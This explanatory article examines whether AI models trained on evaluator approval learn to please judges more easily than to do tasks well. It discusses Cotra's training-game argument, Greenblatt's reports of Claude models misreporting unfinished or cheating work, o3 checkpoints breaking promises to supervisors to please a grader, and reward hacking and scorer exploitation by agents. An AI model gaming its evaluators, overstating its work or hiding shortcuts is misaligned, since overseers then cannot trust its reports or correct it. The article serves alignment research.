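# Whether predicting an evaluator's approval is easier than doing the task well

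## Doing a task, judging it and winning approval

Developers train chatbots, coding assistants and other AI systems partly on judgments of their outputs. The underlying program, called a model, produces text or code, a judge scores it, and training makes outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely. The judge can be a person, a program that runs tests, or another AI model. It often sees only part of the work, such as a final answer without the calculation behind it or a summary without the document it summarizes.

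A model trained on a judge's approval can score well by doing the task properly or by producing whatever that judge tends to accept. Researchers disagree about which is easier for a model, and so about whether training will favour catering to the judge before the model has learned the task. "Predicting approval" can refer to several abilities, and the answer depends on which one is meant.

### How a model learns from verdicts

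The general method is reinforcement learning (RL), which makes a model more likely to repeat behaviour that earned a high score. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company, which makes ChatGPT, does this. Its engineers give the model a prompt, have it write responses, rate them using a set of reward signals, and update the model to make higher-rated responses more likely and lower-rated ones less likely. Correctness affects the update only through the ratings, so an error in a rating causes an error in the same direction in the update.

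Asking people to rate every response would cost too much, so developers usually train a stand-in, the reward model. People compare pairs of responses, and the reward model learns to predict which one they prefer. In the standard formulation, which *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) sets out, the reward model gives response y to prompt x a score r(x, y), and the predicted probability that a person prefers y₁ to y₂ is

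σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Equal scores mean a 50% chance, and a lead of one point means about 73%. The reward model then scores the main model's outputs during training. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the field by an international group of experts, describes it as the principal way of fine-tuning AI models. It also calls positive human feedback "a flawed proxy" for beneficial behaviour, since human error and bias limit it.

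The method depends on raters recognising good work and on the reward model representing their judgements faithfully. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) lists both among the method's strong assumptions. Either can fail without the other. If raters misjudge the work, a faithful reward model reproduces their mistakes, and an unfaithful one adds mistakes that no rater made, even if the raters judge well.

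In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger. The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI began withdrawing the update within three days. Its early assessment was that several changes together had weakened the main reward signal, and that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable answers. The episode shows that a model trained partly on users' approval can please them more while serving them worse, though it does not isolate the effect of the clicks.

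An older, simpler case illustrates most of the terms used here. In OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), people watched pairs of short video clips of a simulated agent and chose the clip closer to the goal. One robot that was supposed to grasp objects learned to put its gripper between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be holding it. The people choosing the clips were the *judge*, and each choice was a *verdict*. The *view* is the part of the work and its results that the judge sees, which here was the video. A *false pass* is a wrong or poor output that the judge accepts, such as a clip of the fake grasp that won approval. The researchers dealt with the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which changed the view so that people could judge depth.

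*Competence* is the rate at which a model does the task as intended, whatever the judge decides. A robot that never grips anything has a competence of zero, however many of its clips people prefer. Write C for competence, a for the share of right outputs that the judge accepts, and f for the share of wrong outputs that it accepts. The model's rate of approval is then

A = C·a + (1 − C)·f.

Suppose 40% of a model's outputs are correct (C = 0.40), and the judge approves 95% of the correct outputs (a = 0.95) and 50% of the wrong ones (f = 0.50). The approval rate is then 0.68. If the model improves at the task until C = 0.50, approval rises to 0.725. If it gets no better at the task but its wrong outputs become more convincing, so that f = 0.60, approval rises to 0.74. In both cases, the training signal shows only a higher average score. The value of f depends on the model as well as the judge,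 because the model's habits determine which wrong outputs the judge sees.

### Four jobs

Suppose a model must summarise a 300-page report of about 75,000 words in 500 words. The judge spends five minutes reading the summary and never opens the report. This example involves four jobs, which require very different amounts of reading.

| Job | In the example | Reading required |
|---|---|---|
| Doing the task | Write a summary that is faithful to the report and keeps what matters | The report: about 75,000 words |
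| Checking an output | Decide whether a given summary is faithful and keeps what matters | The report and the summary: about 75,500 words |
| Predicting a verdict | Decide whether this judge will accept a given summary | The summary: 500 words |
| Producing an accepted output | Write a summary that this judge will accept | Anything from nothing to the whole report |

Checking whether a summary is right is different from predicting what a particular judge will decide about it. A perfect checker and a perfect predictor would agree on every output the judge assesses correctly and disagree on every output the judge gets wrong, so the two jobs would be the same if the judge never erred. The predictor here can get by with reading 500 words only because the judge does almost no checking. A proper check takes as much reading as the task itself, since nobody can tell that a summary omits the main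 finding without knowing what the main finding was.

Many tasks are easier to check than to do, a difference that researchers call the generator–verifier gap. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) note in *The Future of Facts* that people recognise the brilliance of Shakespeare's prose without being able to write it, and that language models can prefer a stronger model's outputs to their own without being able to match them.

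Knowing what a judge likes is not enough to produce an output the judge will approve. Suppose a model could predict with perfect accuracy whether the judge would approve any given summary. It would still have to write a summary to submit. If it wrote drafts independently and one in twenty would pass, it would need twenty drafts on average to find one that passed. If one in a million would pass, it would need a million. This kind of predictor can only be used to reject drafts, not to write them. A predictor that gives a graded score is more useful, because the model can keep small changes that raise the score. Training against a reward model does roughly this across very many prompts.

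In OpenAI's 2017 work, predicting human judgments and learning to do the task were separate steps. The system first fitted a reward function to the judgments, then used RL to learn behaviour that scored well on it, collecting more comparisons from people as it improved. Teaching a simulated figure to do a backflip took about 900 human comparisons, less than an hour of a person's time, while the agent accumulated about 70 hours of simulated experience. Human labour and simulated time are not directly comparable, but the figures show that the agent still needed a lot of practice even with a usable model of what the judge wanted.

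### What 75,000 words against 500 leaves out

Doing the task requires reading 150 times as much as imitating the judge. The ratio is correct, but its importance is easy to overstate.

A model has to write the 500-word summary before anyone can read it. To do that without using the report, it would have to invent a subject, findings and figures that are consistent with each other and with what the judge already knows. If the judge has followed the subject for years, the verdict depends on far more than those 500 words, so a good prediction of it must also take the judge's knowledge into account. The easiest way to get plausible, consistent findings may well be to use the report.

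Word counts also measure a human reader's work better than a model's. A language model given the whole report processes all 75,000 words, whether or not it uses them well. But it can do too little of the work that is harder to count, such as deciding which of the 300 pages matter, reconciling a table in one chapter with a claim in another, and noticing the caveat on page 212.

Learning takes effort too, separate from the effort each summary takes. A model needs past verdicts, perhaps many, to learn this judge's taste, but it can then use what it learned on every later report. Skill at summarising also carries over, though each new report still needs careful reading. Which task is easier can therefore depend on whether the comparison covers one report, ten thousand, or the whole training run.

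Most summaries written with little effort would not be made up. A model might attend only to the first and last ten pages, about 5,000 words or a fifteenth of the report, and write something largely accurate that misses the caveat. The judge would probably accept it, which would be a false pass if the caveat mattered, even though the model had done much of the task. Doing the task and winning approval require much of the same work, and the dispute is about the work they don't share.

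### Modelling the judge, or repeating what paid

Some models predict the judge by reasoning about who is reading and what they will notice. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, uses the term *reward-seeking* for the extent to which a model has an internal representation of its grader and its beliefs about what earns reward influence its behaviour. The study used checkpoints (saved intermediate versions) from a training run of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, before any safety training. In one transcript, a user asks for a random odd number, and stray metadata reveals a grader that rewards even ones. The model reasons about the grader, disregards the request and answers 4.

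The researchers picked that transcript as an illustration, but their main test measures what a model does rather than what it writes about its own reasoning. They trained two copies of the same checkpoint on invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and in the other set the preferences are reversed. They then gave each copy a coding task it could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. For a late checkpoint, the copy that had learned that the grader rewards finishing broke the promise 87% of the time, against 9% for the other copy. If the model had followed the leadership's preferences, the gap would have been reversed, and if it had acted from a fixed habit, there would have been no gap.

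But a model can also win approval without modelling a judge. The researchers' companion post, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), gives the example of a coding model that has learned to mark every difficult test to be skipped. Training reinforces this because it earns reward, and the model need never consider why it does. The computer scientist Scott Emmons made the same distinction when discussing his work on deception with Daniel Filan in *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*. His mathematical definition of deception deliberately does not assume that the system models anyone's beliefs. Trial and error is enough to produce deception if leaving the human with a falsely good impression earns reward.

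*Approval-seeking* is behaviour shaped by what the judge will accept rather than by what the task requires, whether through an explicit model of the judge or through habit. In the summary example, a habit might consist of a confident opening sentence, an exact-looking percentage in each paragraph and a closing line about limitations, all features that happened to appear in drafts that scored well. Because the habit was learned in training, it adds almost no computation to writing a summary, but it may stop working when the judge changes. A model that reasons "this reader has five minutes and no report" has to do that reasoning each time and must get the facts about the reader from somewhere, but it can adjust to a new reader at once.

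Højmark and colleagues point out that a model pursuing the grader's judgment behaves identically to one pursuing the intended objective wherever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. A developer therefore cannot tell from scores alone which kind of model it has, or whether it has either.

### Two comparisons

Whether approval is easier than the task is therefore two questions. The first is whether predicting the verdict on a given output is easier than doing the task. In the summary example, prediction looks much easier, even after the corrections above. The second is whether finding an output that the judge will accept is easier than finding one that is right, and the example does little to settle this. Training acts on outputs, so what a model learns depends on how hard they are to find, and skill at prediction matters to training only as far as it helps find them.

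The easiest output that the judge would accept is never harder to produce than the easiest output that is both right and accepted, because every output of the second kind is also one of the first. Whether it is much easier, and whether training finds it, are open questions.

Winning approval sometimes takes almost no effort. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, asked models whether a Python function was correct. A model could answer BUGGY and supply an input on which the function fails, which a program can confirm. It could also answer CORRECT, which tests cannot confirm because a function that passes them may still fail on other inputs. By design, CORRECT was rewarded without running any tests, so each buggy function stood for one whose bug the tests would miss. On these functions, a model could always get the reward by falsely answering CORRECT, which took one word and no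 prediction. Before RL, one of their coding models supplied a valid failing input in 73.5% of the cases where it tried. If both answers earned one point, honest attempts on buggy functions would average 0.735 points, while answering CORRECT would always earn 1.

No such one-word bluff exists for the 300-page report. There are three answers to whether predicting approval is easier than doing the task well. The first is yes, because a verdict depends on less information than good work does. An output that merely satisfies the judge is therefore easier to reach, and training will tend to reach it first. The second is no, because doing the task well is usually the easiest dependable way to satisfy a judge. Verdicts mostly follow quality, and a model of the judge is one more thing to learn on top of the task. The third is that it depends on how the judge can check the work. An easy, reliable test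 rejects wrong outputs that would otherwise pass, but where no such test exists, as with CORRECT, they get through.

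## The argument that approval is the cheaper target

Some people think approval is the easier target because a judge gives each piece of work limited attention, while the work itself can take almost any amount of effort. In 2022, Ajeya Cotra argued in *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* that a capable model trained on human ratings would score higher by catering to its raters than by being honest with them. In April 2026, Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher, reported in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* that leading models already make their work look better than it is. The following argument combines their claims with a comparison of the effort each target takes.

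1. The judge spends limited effort on a limited view of the work.
2. Imitating the judge therefore has a bounded cost. A model that goes through the same steps as the judge, with the same knowledge, will reach the same verdict.
3. The cost of the task has no such bound. A report can be ten times longer, or a proof ten times deeper, while the judge still spends five minutes on it.
4. Past some level of difficulty, foreseeing the verdict costs less than doing the task.
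5. Judges err in regular ways, so a model can learn which wrong outputs will pass.
6. A model that can foresee the verdict can find an output that earns it, for less than the task would cost.
7. Training reinforces whatever scores well, including outputs that scored well only because the judge was wrong.

Cotra states that raters err systematically and that training rewards outputs that exploit their errors, and Greenblatt suspects that this has happened in today's models. Both assume that the judge's effort is limited. The comparison of difficulty in steps 2 to 4 is a reconstruction and appears in neither source. The argument is weakest at step 6, where it moves from predicting a verdict to finding an output that earns it.

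### What limited effort guarantees

Suppose the judge does B minutes of work per verdict and the model needs at most c minutes to reproduce each of them. Learning the judge's knowledge and habits costs K, spread over N tasks. Foreseeing a verdict then costs at most cB + K/N, and it is cheaper than a task of cost D whenever

D > cB + K/N.

If the judge takes ten minutes, c = 2, and 1,000 hours of learning are spread over 10,000 tasks, the right-hand side is 26 minutes. Predicting the verdict on a week's work would then take far less time than doing the work. For a 15-minute task, the formula does not guarantee that prediction is faster.

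The bound holds only if B includes everything the verdict depends on. If a judge runs a program overnight and glances at the result, B must include the overnight run as well as the glance. A judge can read a thermometer at the end of a chemical experiment in a second, but a model has to predict the chemistry to predict the reading. The bound therefore applies better to judges who read and think about an output than to judges who test it.

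Even where the bound holds, it may not help a model produce an answer. Suppose the task is to find the two prime factors of a 600-digit number. The judge is trivial to imitate because it only multiplies the proposed factors together, which takes an instant. Finding the factors is beyond any known practical method on ordinary computers. Only the right answer passes, so predicting the verdicts does not help the model find it.

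The argument holds only if the judge sometimes passes bad work and a model can easily produce work that gets these false passes. A judge with limited effort is likely to make mistakes, but it may instead fail good work, since a hurried judge can reject everything it cannot confirm. If false passes do exist, a model can exploit them much more easily when they follow a pattern. It would have to search again for each accidental error, whereas one habit, such as leaving out the part most likely to fail, can win approval on thousands of tasks. Whether a given judge has such weaknesses is an empirical question.

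### Cotra's training game

Cotra's argument uses a deliberately simplified scenario in which an imaginary company, Magma, builds a future model called Alex. Magma first trains Alex to predict text and video and to imitate what people do at a computer. It then trains Alex with RL on a wide range of tasks, from mathematical puzzles to business advice, with rewards largely from human ratings. Cotra assumes that Magma wants the most powerful model it can get, that this training is enough to produce a model that can do scientific research by itself, and that Magma takes only the obvious safety measures.

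Such a model would know a lot about its raters. It could learn from their ratings what they look for and what they misunderstand. Magma would also want its assistant to understand its own situation, and a model that can do machine-learning research would know how companies train models like itself. Cotra compares Alex to an English student who knows how a professor's politics affect the marks. If she is right, the model learns most of what it needs to imitate its raters while learning other things, which makes K small.

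She expects Alex to end up *playing the training game*, which means making its behaviour look as desirable as possible to the people running the training while knowingly disregarding their intent wherever it conflicts with reward. Where raters hold a false belief, agreeing with them scores better than correcting them. Her example is a model trained by the Catholic Church in the 1400s that works out that the Earth goes round the Sun. Researchers call a system a human simulator if it gives the answer its human judge would reach. Where raters notice some results more than others, Alex puts more effort into those results, so a supply chain might run more efficiently from day to day but cope worse with a rare shortage.

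A model that plays the game can give the honest answer when that scores best and a different one when it doesn't, so it never scores below an honest model of equal ability. Suppose raters reward a false answer and reject the true one on 20 of 1,000 tasks. An honest model that always knew the truth would earn 980 points, while a model that also knew the raters' mistakes and exploited them would earn all 1,000. Cotra argues that an honest model can at best tie, and only if developers remove every situation in which a model could see that a dishonest answer would score higher.

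None of this shows that predicting approval is easier than doing the task well. The "easiest path" in Cotra's title is the developers' path to powerful AI, not the model's path to a high score. Alex is able to do the tasks, and playing the training game probably takes it more work than honesty does, because it has to keep track of both the truth and what the raters believe. It caters to the raters because that earns more reward. Her argument therefore doesn't depend on approval being easier, but only for a model that already has ability to spare. It applies much less to a weak model early in training, which would turn to approval because the task is too hard for it.

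Several remedies suggest themselves, and Cold Takes' *Appendices*, Cotra's companion to the essay, explains why she thinks the simple ones would change the game without ending it:

- Magma could have better-informed people rate how Alex treats less-informed ones. There will always be some best-informed group that the company can afford, and Alex could act as though that group were always watching.
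- It could require Alex to justify its answers. Cotra expects this to work well in mathematics and physics, where proofs and demonstrations are cheap and decisive. In economics or policy, raters would have to weigh soft arguments, and the most persuasive argument is not reliably the correct one.
- It could use raters with many different views in the hope that their biases cancel out. Some would, but flattery works on almost everyone, and varied conditions also give a model more practice at working out what each situation rewards.

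The most direct objection is that honesty might be easier to learn. Training does not always find the highest-scoring behaviour, and a model might more naturally learn to do what people want than to please them strategically. Cotra thought it risky to bet that training would be powerful enough to produce such a capable model and yet fail in exactly the way developers would find convenient. In Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, Alex Mallen suggests that training might even favour the pursuit of reward, because that goal applies in every task and can be reinforced more often than a trick that works in only one. He adds that models with such goals are far from certain to arise.

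Cotra also conceded that the models of 2022 lacked the creativity and situational awareness that the game requires, so she could learn little from experiments on them. Højmark and colleagues have since tested o3 checkpoints and found at least one model acting on its beliefs about a grader.

### Greenblatt's account of apparent success

Greenblatt, Redwood Research's chief scientist, writes about models he has used himself, mainly Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. He calls the behaviour he sees *apparent-success-seeking*, a fairly general tendency to appear to have performed well, possibly at the expense of other aims. His broadest claim is that models are improving faster at making their outputs seem good than at making them good, especially on work that is hard to check.

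In one of Greenblatt's examples, he asked Opus 4.5 to convert a code base to async, a style of programming in which a program can switch to another job while it waits. The model wrote a clear plan that included tests. It then added async versions of most of the functions but left the program running on the old ones, built none of the interruption points he had asked for, and tested nothing. The existing tests still passed because they ran the old code. In its report, the model presented the old versions as kept for backward compatibility. When Greenblatt asked whether it had done the conversion, it replied that it had not.

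The other cases he describes are similar. A model ran a script to set up some new machines, got error messages, and reported that the job was done. Another built a dataset of questions meant to take several steps of reasoning, but the questions gave away the answer to one of the steps. The model displayed a neat sample without comment, then identified the flaw at once when he asked whether there were any issues. On a larger project, a model merged several parallel attempts at raising a score, one of which got its result by blatant cheating. The model recognised the cheating when he asked about it, but had not flagged it clearly in its summary, and he wasted time tuning the merged version.

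These admissions suggest that the models often had the information they needed to report accurately, though Greenblatt is unsure how available it was to them when they wrote the first report. Still, the misleading reports in these cases did not come from a lack of skill at checking.

Having a second AI review the work helps, but not enough. Reviewers sometimes believe write-ups that claim achievements that never happened, occasionally even when Greenblatt had told them what kind of cheating to look for. He also found that reviewers' assessments could correlate surprisingly poorly with progress, partly because the runs that cheated and overstated their results accomplished less but looked better. Competence C fell and the false-pass rate f rose. The argument predicts this outcome, but the evidence comes from one person's projects.

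Greenblatt guesses that the cause is how RL grades tasks that are hard to check. He noticed that the models tended to skip the trickier parts, where they were more likely to fail and no simple program could test the result. He suspects that training rewarded them for leaving out parts that might have visibly failed and for not mentioning the omission.

He also addresses a difficulty for the whole argument. Training rewards results and does not normally penalise effort, so it is not obvious why a model would favour an easier route. Redwood Research's post suggests two ways in which extra effort might reduce reward. Developers may penalise length, and a model that exceeds the amount of text it can handle at once may fail the task outright. Opus 4.5 often stopped just before it reached that limit. Opus 4.6, whose limit is five times as large, left work badly incomplete much less often, but it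 too tended to stop early, well short of the limit. The explanation therefore fits only in part.

This evidence has substantial limits, since it comes from Greenblatt's own experience, informed by what colleagues have told him. He gives models unusually hard tasks and lets them run unsupervised for long periods, and he expects people who work closely with a model on routine programming to see much less of this behavior. Some colleagues told him that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, oversells its work less. He saw much more cheating with Opus 4.6 than with Opus 4.5, but he changed the kind of work he was doing at about the same time. In many cases he cannot tell whether a model was misbehaving or just not good enough at the task.

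He also doesn't think that these models pursue approval as a coherent aim. He attributes most of the behaviour to a jumble of learned drives and heuristics that did well in training, together with something like motivated reasoning. This fits habit better than an explicit model of the judge, so it supports the claim that training rewards behaviour a judge wrongly approves of, but does little to support the claim that imitating a judge is easy.

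A comment under the post offers some corroboration from AI Village, a public experiment with groups of AI agents. It describes agents that simply marked tasks as completed in one hacking challenge and used a chess engine in a chess tournament against each other.

Greenblatt estimated about a 70% chance that within a year the behaviour would be greatly reduced, or at least no longer among the main obstacles to usefulness, and about a 45% chance that it would be virtually eliminated. Both forecasts are for tasks that are as hard for the models of April 2027 as his tasks were for the models of early 2026, and equally hard to verify. He thinks similar behaviour will very likely persist on tasks where experts often disagree, no program can test the answer, and checking the work may not be much easier than doing it. He thinks commercial pressure will fix the versions of the behaviour that customers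 notice first.

### Later models and a reply

By August 2026 the evidence was mixed. In an interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Ryan Greenblatt said that models were still much likelier than human colleagues to pretend they had finished a task, but that they were improving. Since early 2025 he had expected bad behaviour to become rarer while the worst cases became more serious, and this had roughly happened, apart from a recent spike in misbehaviour. He interpreted OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.6 Sol as showing more of several kinds of misbehaviour than GPT-5.5 had shown. An outside evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol by METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, does not settle the matter because it focused on the model's capabilities rather than its alignment. METR did not consider even its own time-horizon figures for the model robust.

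Patel argued that much of this came from a lack of ability. A teenager in a job beyond his skills will also pretend to know what he is doing, and the pretence should fade as he learns. Greenblatt answered that a well-aligned model would say that it was struggling. But he agreed that the problem occurred mostly on tasks near the limit of what models can do. When a task is easy for them, he said, the best strategy is often to do it well.

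Patel also asked why punishing the cheating that developers catch would not teach models to stop cheating. Greenblatt answered that it does to some extent, but that the outcome depends on how this compares with all the cheating that was rewarded because nobody noticed it.

Whether faking scores better than honest work can depend on how often the model succeeds and how often the judge accepts fakes. Suppose an honest attempt scores one point if it succeeds and zero if it fails, while a faked result scores one point if the judge accepts it and loses one point if the judge catches it. If the judge accepts 60% of fakes, faking averages 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 points, so a model that succeeds at 90% of such tasks does better by working honestly, and a model that succeeds at 10% does better by faking. If the judge accepts only half of the fakes, faking averages zero, and an honest attempt with any chance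 of success does better. If the judge accepts 80%, faking averages 0.6 points, and even a model that succeeds at half of the tasks does better by faking.

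## The argument that doing the task well is the cheaper way to approval

In the last example, faking was worthwhile only if the judge accepted more than half of the fakes. The argument that doing the task is the easier route to approval assumes stricter judges and rests on four claims: good judges mostly pass good work, a model can exploit only errors that follow a pattern, training on reward does not make reward the model's aim, and judges can keep up because checking work is easier than doing it.

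### When the judge rarely errs

Suppose a model gets 60% of its outputs right, and the judge accepts 95% of the right ones and 2% of the wrong ones. Its approval rate is 0.57 + 0.008 = 0.578, and right outputs make up 98.6% of what the judge accepts. If the model improves to 70% right, approval rises by 9.3 points. If it instead doubles the share of its wrong outputs that the judge accepts, approval rises by 0.8 points. Getting more wrong outputs accepted adds almost nothing to approval, so even training that rewards only approval should mostly teach the task.

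The weak point is that the judge's 2% rate of missing mistakes is an average over the mistakes the model happens to make. One ordinary mistake in fifty might be a kind the judge always misses. A model that learned to make that mistake on purpose would win approval every time, while a perfectly competent model would win it 95% of the time. The judge's low error rate on honest work therefore guarantees little once training starts to favour whatever the judge approves.

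Training can only reinforce behaviour that the model tries, so it may never find a weakness in the evaluator. *Investigating reward hacking*, from the non-profit AI lab EleutherAI, describes training runs in which the program checking the answers had known holes. The researchers could not get high rates of exploitation from any run they could feasibly study. Many of the apparent exploits were genuine but buggy attempts at the task that got past weak tests. This result may not carry over to the much larger runs of commercial developers.

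*Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* (2026) gives evidence against this argument. It describes four test environments with small loopholes, in which models learned to overclaim that their answers were correct, to copy text that raised an automatic score, and to alter a score field they could access. In some cases the models' normal performance held steady or improved while the shortcut became more common, so learning the task does not stop a model from also learning the loophole.

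### Random errors and regular ones

A judge can err often without giving a model anything to exploit. Suppose three judges assess summaries. One never errs. A distracted judge fails one summary in ten at random. A gullible judge is always right, except that it passes any summary ending with a list of limitations. The table gives the approval rate of four strategies.

| Strategy | Summaries that are right | Accurate judge | Distracted judge | Gullible judge |
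|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful work | 90% | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Quick work | 60% | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| Quick work plus the list | 60% | 0.60 | 0.54 | 1.00 |
| Invention plus the list | 0% | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |

The distracted judge takes a tenth off every score, which leaves the order unchanged. A model can't regain those points by adding anything to its summaries, so it can raise its score only by getting more summaries right. With the gullible judge, adding one paragraph raises the score more than any amount of care would.

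Random errors can also go in both directions. If a judge reversed one verdict in ten, careful work would score 0.82 and quick work 0.58, while invention would gain a little but still come last at 0.10. The lead of careful over quick work would shrink from 0.30 to 0.24, and a developer would need nearly twice as many verdicts to tell them apart with the same confidence. These errors slow learning but don't push it towards the judge's weaknesses.

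Real judges, however, err in consistent ways. People tend to like agreeable answers, as OpenAI found with GPT-4o. A reward model may pick up a quirk by accident from the particular comparisons in its training data, but after training it gives the same sort of output the same undeserved score every time. The RLHF Book's *Over-Optimization and RLHF's Bad Reputation* describes an experiment in which a large reward model stood in for people's true preferences, and researchers trained smaller reward models on its judgments. When they then optimised a model against one of the smaller reward models, the score from that reward model kept rising, while the score from the large one peaked and fell. Increasing the size of the smaller reward model made the fall later and gentler.

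A model that can resubmit its work can exploit even a judge's random errors. If a judge passes a wrong answer one time in ten and judges each submission independently, 22 submissions give a 90% chance of at least one pass. Wen, Qiu and colleagues observed a version of this in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), where AI agents working on a research problem could submit results to a scoring program without limit. In an extreme case, an agent trained many copies of a model that differed only in their random seed, kept the copy with the best score, and used it to train the next generation.

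Agents also extracted correct answers from the scorer. They submitted each of the two possible answers to a question, kept their other answers the same, and saw which one raised the score. This works even if the scorer makes no errors, as long as agents can query it repeatedly. Submission limits prevented it only when they were as strict as about ten submissions over hundreds of hours of work. In ordinary training, a model has no such access, and lucky passes tend to average out over many examples.

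### Turner's argument that reward is not the aim

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, and that this does not in itself make a model pursue reward. Suppose a developer rewards a robot each time it puts rubbish in a bin. When the reward arrives, the robot's network has been processing rubbish and bins, so training strengthens its routines for recognising and carrying rubbish. If the robot later works out that a button delivers the reward, Turner sees no reason why it would press the button, because training has never strengthened any computation about reward.

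Turner defines a *reward optimizer* as an agent that gets a lot of reward and reliably chooses getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting reward. The definition concerns choices, so an agent could meet it without representing reward internally. Some people argue that training must produce such agents because it selects for high reward. Turner replies that evolution selected for genetic fitness and did not produce people who optimize for it. Selecting for reward also selects for whatever goes along with reward. If a robot earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training selects just as strongly for reaching red objects.

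If Turner is right, training can produce a model that is skilled at the task but has no representation of its judge. His argument counts against reward-seeking but doesn't rule out approval-seeking by habit, since training also rewards computations that produce a false pass. He also limited the argument to training methods that do not plan ahead using a model of the world. Such a method can still produce a model that plans, and that model might plan to get reward.

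By 2025 developers were reporting many cases of "reward hacking", and people asked Turner whether these refuted him. In *2025-Era Reward Hacking Does Not Show That Reward Is the Optimization Target* he answered that the term covers two behaviours. One is raising the reward signal for its own sake, for example by overwriting the reward function to always return the highest possible number. The other, which researchers call specification gaming, is finding unintended ways to produce high-scoring outputs, such as writing the expected test answers into a program. He thinks almost everything observed so far is specification gaming. In one Anthropic experiment, researchers led Claude step by step towards altering its own reward function, and it did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials. He also does not accept a model's writing about "getting high reward" as proof that it is pursuing reward, since the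 phrase may loosely mean "doing well".

Turner predicts that no system will turn into a reward optimizer spontaneously through RL. To count against him, a published result would have to show a system that

- chooses a higher reward signal without task completion over task completion without a higher signal more than 70% of the time, across diverse tasks;
- acquired this behaviour in standard RL, without instructions to maximise reward or training on examples of doing so;
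- tries to influence the reward signal itself, for example by tampering with the reward function or deceiving whatever assigns the reward.

He has become less confident, though. In 2022 he reasoned that reward-seeking would need to develop early in RL, before a system knew what reward was. Language models have read about reward before RL begins, so they may already have the relevant thoughts for training to strengthen.

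Readers of the post raised several objections. One thought that models such as o3 do try to "solve the task", if that means something closer to what earns reward than to what people intend, so tampering with test code counts as solving it. Another asked why the distinction matters, since a model that games its instructions and a model that cares about the reward number itself act alike unless they can overwrite the number. The reply was that the distinction changes what developers need to protect, and that models which keep learning after release may have a reward signal to tamper with. A third reader found literal reward-seeking plausible because many people would stimulate their own reward circuits if they reliably could. Readers also disagreed about a model that was told to minimise a program's running time and overwrote the timer. One saw this as hacking the reward, and another saw it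 as feeding a false input to the reward, like blocking a camera.

The objection that the two kinds of model mostly act alike matters most here, because either kind will depart from the task where the judge errs. More recent evidence also makes it harder to rely on habit alone. Højmark and colleagues also ran their promise-breaking test on an earlier o3 checkpoint, whose beliefs about the grader mattered much less, according to Apollo Research's *All Science Papers*. Depending on those beliefs, it broke the promise 40% or 24% of the time, a gap of 16 points, compared with 78 for the late checkpoint. The researchers also tested a version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b that they had trained to exploit its scoring. Its average shift towards the grader's supposed preference was 86%, compared with 33% for the unmodified model. These results do not meet Turner's conditions, since following a grader's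 preference is different from tampering with the signal, but they suggest that RL can strengthen a model's use of its beliefs about the grader, which is enough for reward-seeking.

### Leike's argument that judges can keep up

Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, argued in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022) that in many fields, evaluating work is easier than producing it. Shoppers can compare phones they could never build, and companies assess employees in far less time than the employees spend working. His most precise example is peer review at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. A paper takes perhaps 1,000 hours to write and four reviews take about 12, yet committees reviewing the same papers agree on acceptance or rejection 77% of the time.

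If checking continues to take this little effort, a person with an AI assistant has the advantage over an equally capable AI doing the work, and can keep rewarding good work as tasks get harder. Leike planned to train AI systems to help people evaluate other AI systems, and to have people evaluate those helpers too. He was encouraged by an experiment in which a model's critiques helped people find 50% more flaws than they found without help.

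The 77% agreement between the committees is weaker evidence than it looks. Two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would agree 62.5% of the time, and committees can also agree because they share a mistaken taste. The figure also supports the opposing view, that predicting approval is easier than doing the task well, since the second committee in effect predicted the first committee's verdict in about 12 hours, without doing the 1,000 hours of research.

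When work is easy to check, the judge can check it carefully and the model can reproduce the verdict. The model can then test its own drafts and get better at the task if the verdict is accurate, but it can also find bad drafts that will pass if the judge makes systematic errors. Which of these happens depends on the judge's errors, even when checking is much easier than doing the task.

Good AI assistance would make the judge harder to imitate. In the earlier example, a model could use 26 minutes of work to reproduce the verdict of a judge who worked for ten minutes. If assistants added the equivalent of 90 minutes of checking, that figure would rise to 206 minutes, and predicting the verdict would no longer be certain to take less work than a three-hour task.

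Leike himself listed exceptions. Signing your name is easier than deciding whether a squiggle is your signature. Buyers of nutritional supplements cannot test what is in the bottle, and low-quality products are often common in that market. He also warned that work designed to deceive may be much harder to evaluate than ordinary work. If a reviewer is afraid to run a program before checking it, rewriting it from scratch might be easier than finding a hidden flaw. NeurIPS reviewers mostly see papers by people trying to do good research, so their record is weak evidence of how well they would judge papers selected for getting past them.

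In January 2026 Leike, now at Anthropic, wrote in *Alignment is not solved* that he was more optimistic about alignment than ever, more because simple changes to training had curbed misbehaviour than because judges could still assess difficult work. His team had spent much of 2025 on "hard fuzzy tasks", which have no clear test of success, and had made little progress. He described supervising models whose actions people no longer understand as an unsolved problem.

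One reader of that post worried that the judges might share the same mistakes. Human science corrects itself partly because different groups err independently, whereas closely related models may all miss the same thing. If three independent judges each miss a flaw one time in five, a majority of them will miss it about one time in ten. If their blind spots are identical, the majority will still miss it one time in five, however many such judges a developer adds.

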